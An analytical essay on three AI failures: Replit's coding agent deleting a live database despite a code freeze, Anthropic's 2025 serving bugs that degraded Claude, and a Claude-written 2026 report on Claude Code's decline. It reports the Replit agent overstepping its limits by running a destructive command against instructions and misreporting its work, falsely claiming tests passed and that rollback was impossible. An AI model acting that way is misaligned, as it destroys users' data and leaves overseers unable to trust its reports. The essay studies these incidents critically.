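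According to SaaStr, the agent's false information about recovery "nearly prevented data recovery". Analytics India Magazine also repeated it, reporting that the deletion could not be reversed and citing "the AI's own logs" as confirmation, although the same article mentioned Masad's one-click restore. Lemkin had posted screenshots of a chat, so the magazine had treated the agent's opinion as a system record.

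### One database for everything

Replit had no barrier between development and live data at the time, so the product's normal design allowed what Masad said should never be possible. His admission makes it sound as if the agent had got past such a barrier. Heise online reports that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production. When Replit later announced separate databases, it wrote that its apps had "until now" used a single one, according to the announcement's opening words, which appear on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

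Lemkin hadn't realised this. SaaStr wrote, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." Replit's labels could also confuse people. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, someone asks why a panel is now labelled "Development Database" when its database holds live user data. The reply was that Replit had changed the label first and would move existing apps to separate databases later.

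With a little work, the agent could probably have found out whether its working database was also the live one. Replit's current documentation page *Development and production* describes how to check which database a published app uses, and one of the checks is whether the newest rows match what the live app shows. In July 2025 the agent could have compared the newest rows in its working database with Lemkin's live site. A match would have strongly suggested that the site used that database. Adding a test record in development and looking for it on the site would have settled the question, but adding the record would have broken the freeze.

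Other clues were less reliable. The DATABASE_URL setting holds the address of the database that an app uses, but the agent would also have needed to see the published app's setting to compare the two. The REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT setting is even less reliable, because it can read "production" in a workspace connected to the development database. Replit now warns users not to rely on it.

The shared database was much easier to discover than the training rewards behind ChatGPT's flattery. The published screenshots give no sign that the agent checked. In its confession it wrote that it had "destroyed all production data", but that doesn't show it knew the data was live when it ran the command. It may have taken the word "production" from Lemkin.

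### Whether the agent lied

Lemkin called all this lying. He wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it" in a post that Athrappully quotes in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (2025). He had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's team, then complained that it was "full of half truths" and hid the worst facts. SaaStr uses the word "deception" and describes an attempt to conceal the deletion.

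He wasn't entirely consistent about it. He often put "lie" in quotation marks, and SaaStr lists the missing documentation among the causes. In *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025), he says that all AIs "lie" and that this is "as much a feature as a bug". That reads more like a general view of how models work than an accusation that this agent had a plan.

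The agent's false claim about the rollback was a lie only if the agent knew that the rollback worked. Nobody has produced evidence that it knew, and it had no obvious reason to keep Lemkin from his data. Replit attributed the claim to "hallucination", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, similarly said in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* that a model "does not know what it doesn't know" and predicts whatever sounds right.

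Lemkin has a stronger case about the unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. He reported that the agent had claimed they passed, and that he learned otherwise only when a batch job failed and he pressed it to explain. An agent that runs tests normally gets the results back in its context, and one that never ran them has no results to report. Either way, the agent probably had enough information to tell that its claim was false or baseless, and missing documentation about rollbacks doesn't explain the error. This doesn't prove intent, but Lemkin was right that the agent sometimes misreported its own work.

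In an August 2025 Ars Technica article, *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, the journalist Benj Edwards called the agent's answer confabulation, meaning a plausible story produced without knowledge or any intention to deceive. In his view, the user's mistake is to ask, because a chatbot that has to explain itself will write something that sounds like an explanation even if it has no basis for one.

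Edwards's argument goes further than Masad's account. If missing documents were the only problem, an agent that had them should give good answers. Edwards's argument implies that this agent would answer well about rollbacks, because it could read about them, but would still make up its reasons for running a command. That seems right about the "panic". It is too harsh about the rest of the answer, because Lemkin did learn the name of a command by asking the agent, and that is a better starting point for an investigation than knowing only that something happened.

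The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected to how Lemkin had asked. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that a model picks up a persona from the conversation so far and tends to stay in character. If it has called the user "bro" once, it is likely to do so again. Making it grovel over a mistake therefore moves it from "competent assistant" towards "incompetent assistant" and makes more mistakes likely. Goedecke recommends correcting the model briefly and carrying on. Starting a new conversation may be better, and editing the message before the mistake is better still, where the product allows it.

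Goedecke was writing about the quality of the agent's later work, but his argument may also apply to its false claims about recovery, which heise online says came after the confession. A model that has just described a catastrophe in detail might well continue in the same tone and say that nobody can undo it. Similarly, Edwards thought that Lemkin's worried questions had prompted an equally worried answer. Both explanations are plausible, but neither writer tested his on the Replit agent.

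Replit could have tested these explanations. According to Soto, App History restored what the agent knew at the time of the checkpoint, along with the code and data. Replit could have returned the agent to a point just after the deletion and asked, in neutral words, how to recover the data. It could then have repeated this with an angry question, and again with the quick-start guide in the agent's context, running each version several times because a model's answers vary. If the neutral question alone had produced a correct answer, the missing documents would look less important. If only the guide had made a difference, Masad's explanation would look much stronger. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a similar method, but Replit has not reported trying it.

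Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim. That might have worked, but models also change correct answers when challenged, so a second answer from the same agent wouldn't have been much better evidence than the first. Trying the rollback settled the question. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly, who was interested in how agents recover after something breaks, counted the bad advice as a separate failure from the deletion. Vanlightly's *Remediation* argues that people who build agents need to give recovery as much attention as the original task.

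### The promised postmortem and the fixes

In his July 20 post, Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reported. Replit was therefore naming causes and announcing remedies before it had finished investigating. Some of this was reasonable without an investigation, because live and test databases should be separate.

Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. The nearest thing is its 589-word post of July 29, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which mentions Lemkin by name. Judging by the summary in Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), the post is mainly a list of safety features. Masad also gave an interview to Fast Company, published with "what really happened" in the headline. The article's opening paragraphs, reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de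 datos*, describe the episode as less than a catastrophic software failure and credit Replit with recovering the data. Lemkin's posts give the impression that he recovered it himself using Replit's rollback button, so both accounts may be fair.

A proper postmortem would have given the time of the command, the state of the database just before it, and the contents of the agent's context when it said recovery was impossible. Without those details, the changes Replit made afterward are the best evidence of what it thought had gone wrong.

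Replit made the agent search the company's documentation before answering. This treats the false claim about rollbacks as the result of missing information, and it should help with questions that the documentation answers. SaaStr wrote that the agent would now "presumably" describe the recovery options correctly, but Replit published no before-and-after test.

Replit responded to the code freeze problem with a chat-only mode, later released as Plan Mode, in which a user can discuss a project with the agent without changing the code. The need for this mode suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been only text in the agent's context. Replit had no lock to enforce it, so the agent could read the instruction and still act against it. Lemkin found this out again on July 20, when the agent broke another freeze seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce one. SaaStr doubted that the new mode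 would solve the problem, because it prevents changes only while the user stays in it.

None of the fixes that Masad announced addressed panic, the motive the agent gave for the deletion. He also didn't announce a general pause before risky commands, which Replit might have added if it thought haste was the cause. Replit seems to have given the agent's explanation of its motive no weight.

Replit's most important change was to separate the development and production databases. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, it released this as a beta that July, with the development database as the default place to try out changes. The separation would not have stopped the agent from ignoring Lemkin's instructions, but the agent would have wiped test data instead of live data. Replit also changed how an app's database structure gets from development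 to production. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Thom explains that a shared database had made structural changes simple but risky, and that the company chose to carry them across with a deterministic process, which gives the same result each time. This leaves less to the agent's judgement. When the agent needs to look at live data, it now reads a copy it cannot alter.

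Replit had already been planning this fix before the deletion. *Safe Vibe Coding* had announced separate development and production databases in May, two months earlier. The company evidently knew about the risk. Masad's post presented the separation as work begun over that weekend and didn't mention the earlier announcement. Moving everyone took much longer, and some older apps were still running on shared databases the following year. Replit set June 8, 2026 as the date for shutting those down.

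## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

The Replit agent had a chance to find out what it had done, because an agent can usually read the commands it has run. Claude had much less evidence of what had gone wrong in August 2025, when faults in the serving stack made some of its answers worse. On September 17, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the decline to three faults, all active at once in the last days of August.

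| Fault | Models and dates | Possible sign in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5, with a fix on September 4 | Often none |
| Rare tokens got a high probability | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters, broken code |
| Most probable token disappeared | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | A worse word, seldom an obvious one |

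Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model produces one at a time. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Claude models, listed from largest to smallest.

### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up servers to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. On August 5, before the launch, its routing software began sending some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests there, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

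Anthropic did not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some methods of extending a model's context window make the same adjustment to every input, regardless of length, and slightly harm the model's performance on short ones. That may be the reason, but it is a guess.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how badly the fault affected each user.

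Suppose that 100 people send ten requests each and that 16% of all the requests are misrouted. If each request is routed independently, a person has a 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%, chance of having none misrouted. Around 83 people then have at least one misrouted request, and most of them have only one or two. If routing is perfectly sticky, so that all of a person's requests are routed the same way, 16 people have all ten misrouted and the other 84 have none. The real system was somewhere in between, and Anthropic did not publish how many people had one misrouted request and how many had dozens. Stickiness helps explain why some users were furious while others thought nothing had changed.

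The rate of misrouting also depended on where people had bought access to Claude. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Claude could not detect the misrouting and had no record of it to consult. A user who asked why an answer was so poor was probably still being routed to the wrong server, so the explanation would have come from the same faulty set-up as the answer.

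### Thai words in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

Here Claude at least had a visible symptom, but several wrong explanations would have seemed plausible, such as a quirk of multilingual training or a high temperature setting.

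A model may not even suspect the serving stack. In one trial from the temperature experiments described earlier, Comşa and Shanahan told a Gemini model that it had a temperature setting and asked whether it was high or low (*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*). The setting was high, and the model denied having one in an odd, ungrammatical reply that was itself a symptom of the high temperature. Song and colleagues later scored models' guesses about their own temperature and found them no better than chance.

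Anthropic found part of the Thai-character fault early. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces an August 29 notice in which Anthropic told users that Opus 4.1 had been worse for some requests between August 25 and 28. Users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling". Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack (also called the serving stack), which it had reversed for Opus 4.1 and was still reversing for Opus 4.

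The notice was presumably about the Thai-character fault, since the models and dates match closely. If so, Anthropic had reversed the change on one model by August 28 but left Sonnet 4 with the fault until September 2. The postmortem doesn't explain the delay.

### The most probable token disappears

The remaining fault was the hardest to find, and it takes some explaining.

Before the software draws a token at random, it discards most of the candidates, which would be nonsense. It keeps only the most probable ones, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Finding them requires sorting the candidates, which is slow because each Claude model is spread across tens of chips or more. Anthropic therefore used a faster method called approximate top-k. In theory, it could make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter.

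In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero, a setting that should make the software always choose that token. This happened because Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs, could convert some steps to 32-bit precision to make them faster. The most probable token could then differ from one step to another.

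A simplified example shows how a token can be lost this way. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.62. The 16-bit format cannot hold 0.62 exactly, so one step rounds it to the nearest value it can hold, about 0.6211, and records that as the highest probability. A later step, working in 32 bits, keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the recorded figure. The top token's probability is still 0.6200 in that step, so the software discards it.

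Anthropic added a workaround that December. On August 26, 2025 (August 25 elsewhere in the postmortem), it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), the method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

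Here is what that does to an answer, with invented numbers. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and Claude gives four candidates these probabilities:

| Token | Normal probability | After the bug drops the first |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Perth | 0.08 | 0.21 |

All four are needed to reach 0.99, so the threshold removes none of them. When the bug drops Canberra, the other three add up to only 0.38, and the software divides each by 0.38 so that they sum to 1. Sydney's probability rises from 21% to 55% (0.21/0.38). Claude can no longer give the correct answer, which it would normally give 62% of the time. At temperature zero, the software picks Sydney every time instead of Canberra.

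If the draw produces "Sydney", the software adds that word to the context and Claude continues from there. On the next turn, Claude can read "Sydney" but not the four probabilities, and nothing in the text shows that Canberra was a candidate, let alone the most likely one.

If the user then asks why it said Sydney, Claude might well answer that it confused Australia's largest city with its capital. People often make that mistake, and most users would accept the explanation. In this example it would be false, because the model had assigned Canberra by far the highest probability and the error occurred afterwards.

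### Whether a model can notice a bad draw

A model may have more to go on than the text of the conversation. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found a signal inside Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that tracks how unlikely the latest token was according to the model's own earlier prediction. They measure this surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability. In the invented example, the surprise is 0.48 for Canberra, 1.56 for Sydney, and 13.8 for a Thai word with a one-in-a-million chance.

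So if Claude has a similar signal, the Thai word should stand out sharply, but Sydney would not. The software would pick Sydney about one time in five even when everything was working, so its surprise is only 1.56.

The bug would be easier to detect in a long reply. When the software draws tokens correctly, their average surprise equals the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For the four cities, the entropy is 1.04. With Canberra missing, the average surprise rises to 1.96 because the software chooses tokens to which the model gave lower probabilities. If the bug occurred often enough, a monitoring program with access to the probabilities could detect the higher average over a few hundred tokens.

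It is much less clear that a model could tell a user about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey also put words at the start of Llama's reply, such as "Haggis is" after a request to think of any food, and asked the model whether the start of its answer had come from someone else. Llama often detected the insertion. In the five subject areas they concentrated on, where detection was most reliable, the probability it gave to the correct verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. But when they traced how it reached the verdict, they found that it compared the topic of the reply with what it had settled on while reading the user's message, and did not use the surprise signal.

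Such a comparison could catch an answer about haggis when the model was going to write about pizza. It would probably miss the usual result of a dropped token, which is a slightly worse word in an answer that stays on topic. The models in the study were also much less capable than the best models of 2026, and nobody seems to have run the experiment with a real serving fault.

### What users suspected

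By late August, developers were comparing bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who found Claude "significantly dumber" and mentions others who accused Claude of lying about the changes it had made to their code. Some thought Anthropic was throttling Claude on purpose. Others suspected that it had switched to quantized versions, which store a model's numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run. Some blamed the people complaining, saying their conversations had grown too long or their code too complicated.

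In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) called the August 29 notice notable because complaints that a model's answers have got worse often turn out to be unfounded. In this case, the users were right.

They were less successful at identifying the cause. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post of September 9, connects the decline with new usage limits of August 28. Its author thought Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and broken something or "intentionally degraded quality to manage load, then lied about it". The post asks for routing percentages and exact rollout times, and demands a real postmortem. Anthropic supplied much of this eight days later. The author had also seen Opus 4.1 lose track of a 7,000-word document. The post doesn't date this failure, and the only Opus 4.1 fault confirmed in the postmortem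 lasted from August 25 to 28, so the failure may have had another cause.

The guesses were more technical on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In the thread *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), also from September 9, one commenter was sure that Anthropic had degraded Claude "100% on purpose" because it was short of capacity or losing money. Another suspected that Anthropic was using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the easy words and the large one checks them, and had made the check too lenient. This guess was wrong, but the commenter added that such a mistake would distort the choice of words only slightly and show up only over thousands of tokens, which fairly describes the dropped-token bug.

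Two other people came closer. One guessed at floating-point arithmetic, which is where Anthropic's precision mismatch arose. The other asked what could cause this apart from sending requests to the wrong model, and Anthropic had been sending requests to the wrong servers. Neither had inside information, but both knew how such systems tend to fail and presented their ideas as guesses. Claude could have given a similarly useful answer, since its training covers much of the same general knowledge, as long as it made clear that it was guessing.

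Anthropic twice denied deliberately degrading its models. In its September 9 status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), it wrote that it never intentionally makes its models worse "as a result of demand or other factors". The technical details of the postmortem fit the denial. The bugs hit different models on different dates, which would be unlikely if Anthropic had been trying to save money. Anthropic also gave up a little efficiency to fix the problem when it replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k.

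People who suspected cost-cutting had some grounds for it. Approximate top-k was used to save time, a speed optimisation put the Thai words into answers, and a load-balancing change made the misrouting much worse. In its August 29 notice, Anthropic said it often makes changes to improve "the efficiency and throughput of our models". Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, acknowledged capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August in an apology quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose to give people worse answers, but it risked doing so by making Claude faster and cheaper to serve, and for several weeks it didn't know that answers had got worse as a result.

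### What Claude said about it

Many users must have asked Claude what was wrong with it that summer, but no dated, word-for-word record of its answers about these faults appears to be public. The postmortem therefore can't be compared with Claude's own account claim by claim.

The nearest thing to Claude's own account is an analysis posted to Hacker News on September 9. *Claude Code Performance Degradation* (iteebz, 2025) describes "systematic version testing with Claude Code", which may mean that Claude helped run the tests or only that it was being tested. In the post, iteebz blames system reminders, short notes that Claude Code inserts into the model's context, for example to point out that the to-do list is empty. By September, according to iteebz, these had become so frequent that they constantly interrupted Claude's reasoning. The author rules out changes to the model as the cause and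 advises everyone to go back to a version from July.

The reminders were real and may well have been a nuisance, but the tests don't show that they caused the decline. iteebz reports how often reminders appeared in different versions but gives no scores for the quality of the answers. iteebz also claims nine versions but lists seven. Going back to an older version of Claude Code would change the reminders but would not repair a server at Anthropic. iteebz treats the overlap with Anthropic's dates as confirmation, but anything else that changed in late August would also have overlapped with them.

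If Claude did contribute to this analysis, it blamed something it could read and missed causes that were hidden from it. People had made the same mistake in April, when they read ChatGPT's system prompt and blamed the line about matching the user's vibe. A theory about text in Claude Code would have been more likely to be right in spring 2026, when Anthropic traced another decline to changes in that product and found that its inference layer was unaffected.

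A second document, *Claude Quality Crisis*, was probably finished before the first of these faults began, though it is easy to mistake for Claude's account of them. It is undated, but the latest events in it are from July 2025. It is a public "artifact", a document that someone has made and shared with Claude's own tools. It blames Claude's decline on quantization, altered sampling settings and shortened inputs, and recommends that technical users cancel their subscriptions. It takes these causes from an outside blogger's analysis of November 2024. The document suggests that Claude will write a harsh report on Claude when the sources are harsh, but it is not evidence of what was happening on the servers.

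Claude has had access to the servers' data since then, at least inside Anthropic. In the 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, one of the engineers who keep Claude running, describes using it to investigate outages and finding it "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, while investigating a burst of server errors, Claude found that about 200 accounts were all sending requests with exactly 22 images. It then found some 4,000 accounts created in the same way and told Palcuie to treat the matter as fraud.

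Claude was much worse at identifying causes. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of work already done on each conversation, so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. When a cache breaks, the servers have to redo that work. On the graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles at the moment the errors start. Every time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note helped with this case, but Claude kept confusing correlation with cause in others.

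Many users had also blamed demand in September 2025. People naturally suspect demand when a busy service gets worse, and a graph showing requests and errors rising together seems to confirm it. Had Claude seen the telemetry that September, it might have found the misrouted requests very quickly, since it is best at searching logs. It might equally have seen quality fall after a load-balancing change and wrongly reported that Anthropic was short of servers.

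Palcuie also has Claude draft postmortems. Claude does the tedious work of assembling a timeline well, but it tends to settle on one root cause when there were several, and it doesn't know the history of the system. That history mattered for the top-k bug, which an investigator could explain only by knowing why someone had added a workaround eight months earlier. Palcuie's team now tells Claude to leave a note for a human wherever it is unsure, and nobody treats the document as finished until people have dealt with all the notes.

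### Why Anthropic missed the faults

Anthropic had far more information than Claude or its users, but it still took weeks to find the faults. Before releasing a change, it ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model by hand, and deployed to a small group of servers. None of these checks caught the faults. Anthropic's main explanation is that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

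Suppose, for illustration, that Claude normally passes 80% of a 500-question test but only 60% on the wrong servers. Its expected score falls to 79.84% with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and to 76.8% with 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour. Chance alone typically moves the score on a test of this size by about 1.8 points in either direction. The smaller drop would be impossible to see, and an engineer could reasonably attribute even the larger one to chance.

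Claude also often recovers from a single mistake. If a badly sampled token puts the wrong variable name into a program, Claude may notice when the program fails and correct it. A benchmark that checks only the finished program records a pass, but a user has to wait while Claude fixes the mistake and may have to pay for the extra tokens.

The tests may not have gone through the part of the system that was broken. Anthropic promised to start running quality evaluations continuously on its "true production systems" to catch problems like the misrouting, which suggests that its earlier tests did not run on those systems, or did not run often enough.

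Users' complaints could have filled the gap, but they were hard to use. Each fault produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates, so together the complaints looked random. Anthropic's privacy limits also made them harder to investigate, particularly when users hadn't submitted a conversation as feedback. One of the Hacker News commenters described growing ruder to Claude as its answers got worse. Angry instructions may themselves produce worse answers, so users may have partly caused some of the problems they reported in good faith.

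Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic's staff had both dates but didn't connect them at first, because the change was routine and nobody expected it to affect quality.

The top-k bug was difficult even for engineers who knew where to look, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually reduced the problem to a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent it to the XLA engineers responsible for the algorithm. The code is much stronger evidence than OpenAI gave for what made its update sycophantic, because other engineers could run it and watch it fail.

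InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. The published test code only printed its results for someone to look at, and Anthropic's list of remedies relied mostly on more evaluations. The criticism seems fair, because a small automatic test comparing approximate top-k with an exact sort would have checked for the fault directly, whereas a benchmark can detect it only through its effect on thousands of answers. Such a test might still have missed a bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes, unless it varied them.

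Anthropic's evidence also varies in strength by model. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports "compatible" with the bug, and it reversed the change there on September 12. For Sonnet 4, it stated as fact in its September 9 status notice that a fault matching this one had affected some requests. In the postmortem, it wrote only that the bug could have affected the model, because its engineers had investigated at length without reproducing it there. Anthropic still reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution. The reversal couldn't show whether the bug had affected Sonnet 4, because Anthropic fixed the Thai-character fault and the misrouting on that model at about the same time, and those repairs could have produced any improvement users noticed.

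## Claude Code's decline in early 2026 and the report Claude wrote about it

Most of Claude's answers about the serving faults of 2025 are lost, but its account of the next decline is public and runs to thousands of words. In early 2026 many developers found that Claude Code had become careless. A long complaint posted on April 2 on GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs, included a statistical report that Claude had written. Anthropic published its postmortem on April 23. Claude's report and the postmortem are probably the fullest pair of accounts of any single AI failure.

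### Who wrote the report

The complaint came from the GitHub account StellarAccident. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the account to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, who had linked to it from LinkedIn. She wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering" and that her team had analyzed months of logs to find out why.

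The logs seem to have come from Ben Vanik. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a copy of the report posted by benvanik (2026), includes the line "Produced by claude based on my extensive data". In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the complaint, the user noxa claimed to be the report's author and linked to one of Vanik's scripts. The report ends with a note in Claude's voice, which begins "This report was produced by me" and gives the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

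Claude wrote the report using data Vanik supplied, and it was filed from Laurenzo's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls it an independent audit by Laurenzo and doesn't mention Vanik's or Claude's contribution.

Vanik's part matters because nobody has published the instructions he gave Claude. Posting on Hacker News as noxa, he firmly believed that Anthropic had cut the amount of reasoning subscribers got and had hidden the reasoning text "so no one could notice". If he told Claude this before it started the report, its conclusions may partly reflect his theory.

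### What Claude found in the logs

Claude analysed 6,852 session logs from four programming projects, covering January 30 to April 1. The logs contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning text. Claude's simplest measure was how many files Claude Code read for each edit it made.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
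| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent can easily damage a file by editing it without reading it first. In one pattern Claude describes, the agent inserted new code between a function and the comment explaining it.

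The counts of reads and edits are the report's best evidence. Session logs record reads and edits even without the reasoning text, so Anthropic's display settings could not distort the counts. Anyone with the logs could repeat the count, and noxa urged other users to look for the same shift in their own logs.

The cause of the shift is harder to determine. Judging from Claude's percentages, the first period contained only about 1,160 edits, against roughly 14,900 in the third. Vanik had also expanded his work, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system in February to between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. One Hacker News commenter suspected that all these agents had produced code so tangled that no AI could maintain it. Claude mentions the expansion only to explain the rising cost, and never considers whether it also changed how many files an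 edit required. A count within a single project, on similar tasks, would have helped identify the cause.

Some of Claude's other numbers are unreliable. Vanik had written a "stop hook", a script that ran whenever Claude tried to end its turn and made it continue if its message contained a phrase like "good stopping point". Claude counted 173 violations in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But Vanik added each phrase after an incident where Claude tried to stop, so the hook may not have existed before March 8, and Claude doesn't mention searching older logs for the phrases. The total is also doubtful, because Claude's categories of violation add up to 149 and its daily counts add up to 176.

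A bigger problem with the cost estimate is that most of February's requests to the model must be missing from the count. Claude counted 1,498 requests that month, but Vanik entered 5,608 prompts, and a prompt normally takes at least one request. Claude compared the February count with March's 119,341, calculated an 80-fold rise, and blamed much of it on wasted work. It warned that January's data were incomplete but gave no such warning for February.

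A commenter called it "a bit ironic" to have the tool that can't think write the report on that problem. Vanik had already joked that any mistakes in the report were due to Anthropic not letting Claude think any more. The mistakes don't affect the fall in reading, which is large and lasts for weeks.

### The theory about hidden reasoning

Vanik's logs included readable reasoning text until early March, when Anthropic rolled out a setting that left it out. By Claude's count, the text was missing from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on March 5, 58.4% on March 8, and all of them from March 12. Someone had separately reported worse quality on March 8. In its summary, Claude wrote that the rollout "correlates precisely" with the decline.

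According to Claude, a model with little room to reason does whatever takes the least effort, so it edits without reading, stops early and picks the simplest fix.

Claude used signature lengths to estimate how much Claude Code had reasoned after its reasoning text disappeared from the logs. A signature is a string of characters attached to each block of reasoning, and it stays in the log even when the text does not. In 7,146 blocks that had both, longer signatures went with longer text, with a correlation of 0.971 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

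| Period | Estimated median length of reasoning text |
|---|---|
| January 30 – February 8 | 2,200 characters |
| Late February | 720 |
| March 1 – 5 | 560 |
| From March 12, with all the text hidden | 600 |

Almost all of the drop came before the text disappeared, and the estimate was slightly higher afterwards than just before. The number of files read per edit also fell early, from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week.

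Claude noticed this and wrote later in the report that reasoning had shrunk by about two-thirds by late February, and that the rollout then hid the reduction from users. Claude's numbers support this theory much better than the one in the summary.

Claude also thought that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to how busy its servers were. It found more variation between hours of the day after March 8 than before, and concluded that the time of day hadn't mattered while Anthropic was being generous. But its own medians for the earlier period were 553 characters in working hours and 607 outside them. Those are about as low as the later figures of 589 and 485, so they show no sign that Anthropic was more generous before March 8. The most extreme hourly figure came from only 13 blocks. Claude also named 5 p.m. as the worst hour, although its table gives a lower figure for 7 p.m.

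In the closing note, Claude wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not," and added that it just produced worse output without understanding why. This is believable because a model can't compare its earlier reasoning with what it would have written under a different setting, even if the harness has kept that reasoning and the model can reread it.

The rest of the note is less careful. Claude wrote that the stop hook caught it saying things it "would never have said in February", which sounds like a memory but can only have come from the logs. Claude ended the note with "Please give me back my ability to think", assuming that Anthropic had taken it away.

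### Cherny's replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6 under the username bcherny. He called the rollout a "UI-only change", meaning that it affected what users saw but not how much Claude reasoned. It saved time because Anthropic no longer had to summarize the reasoning for display, and users could turn the summaries back on. He suspected that the logs had misled Claude, which "may not realize that the thinking is still there" when it finds none in a transcript.

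Cherny's reply is a good answer to the report's summary but not to its estimates. Claude knew that the hidden reasoning existed, because it counted 10,725 hidden blocks and estimated their length. But the reply raises another doubt about those estimates. If the readable text had always been a summary, Claude was measuring the length of summaries, which can show at most a relative decline.

Cherny didn't deny that Claude was reasoning less, and he named "two changes in Feb" that would have had an effect. The first was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic made it the default with the launch of Opus 4.6, a change Cherny dated to February 9. The second was a lower default effort setting. He dated that to March 3, so it can't explain a drop that had happened by late February.

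The first date, February 9, is a problem for Claude's report because its baseline for the length of reasoning ended the day before. Much of the good work in the logs may therefore have come from an earlier model, even though Claude described the logs as "my own". Claude never considers that the change of model could have altered how many files Claude Code read, with or without adaptive thinking.

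Vanik, posting as noxa in the Hacker News thread, wrote that the reasoning had shrunk even with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking off. If so, neither of the changes in Cherny's explanation should have affected those sessions, but Vanik didn't give dates for the settings. Vanik also estimated that about a tenth of the earlier reasoning remained, while Claude estimated about a quarter.

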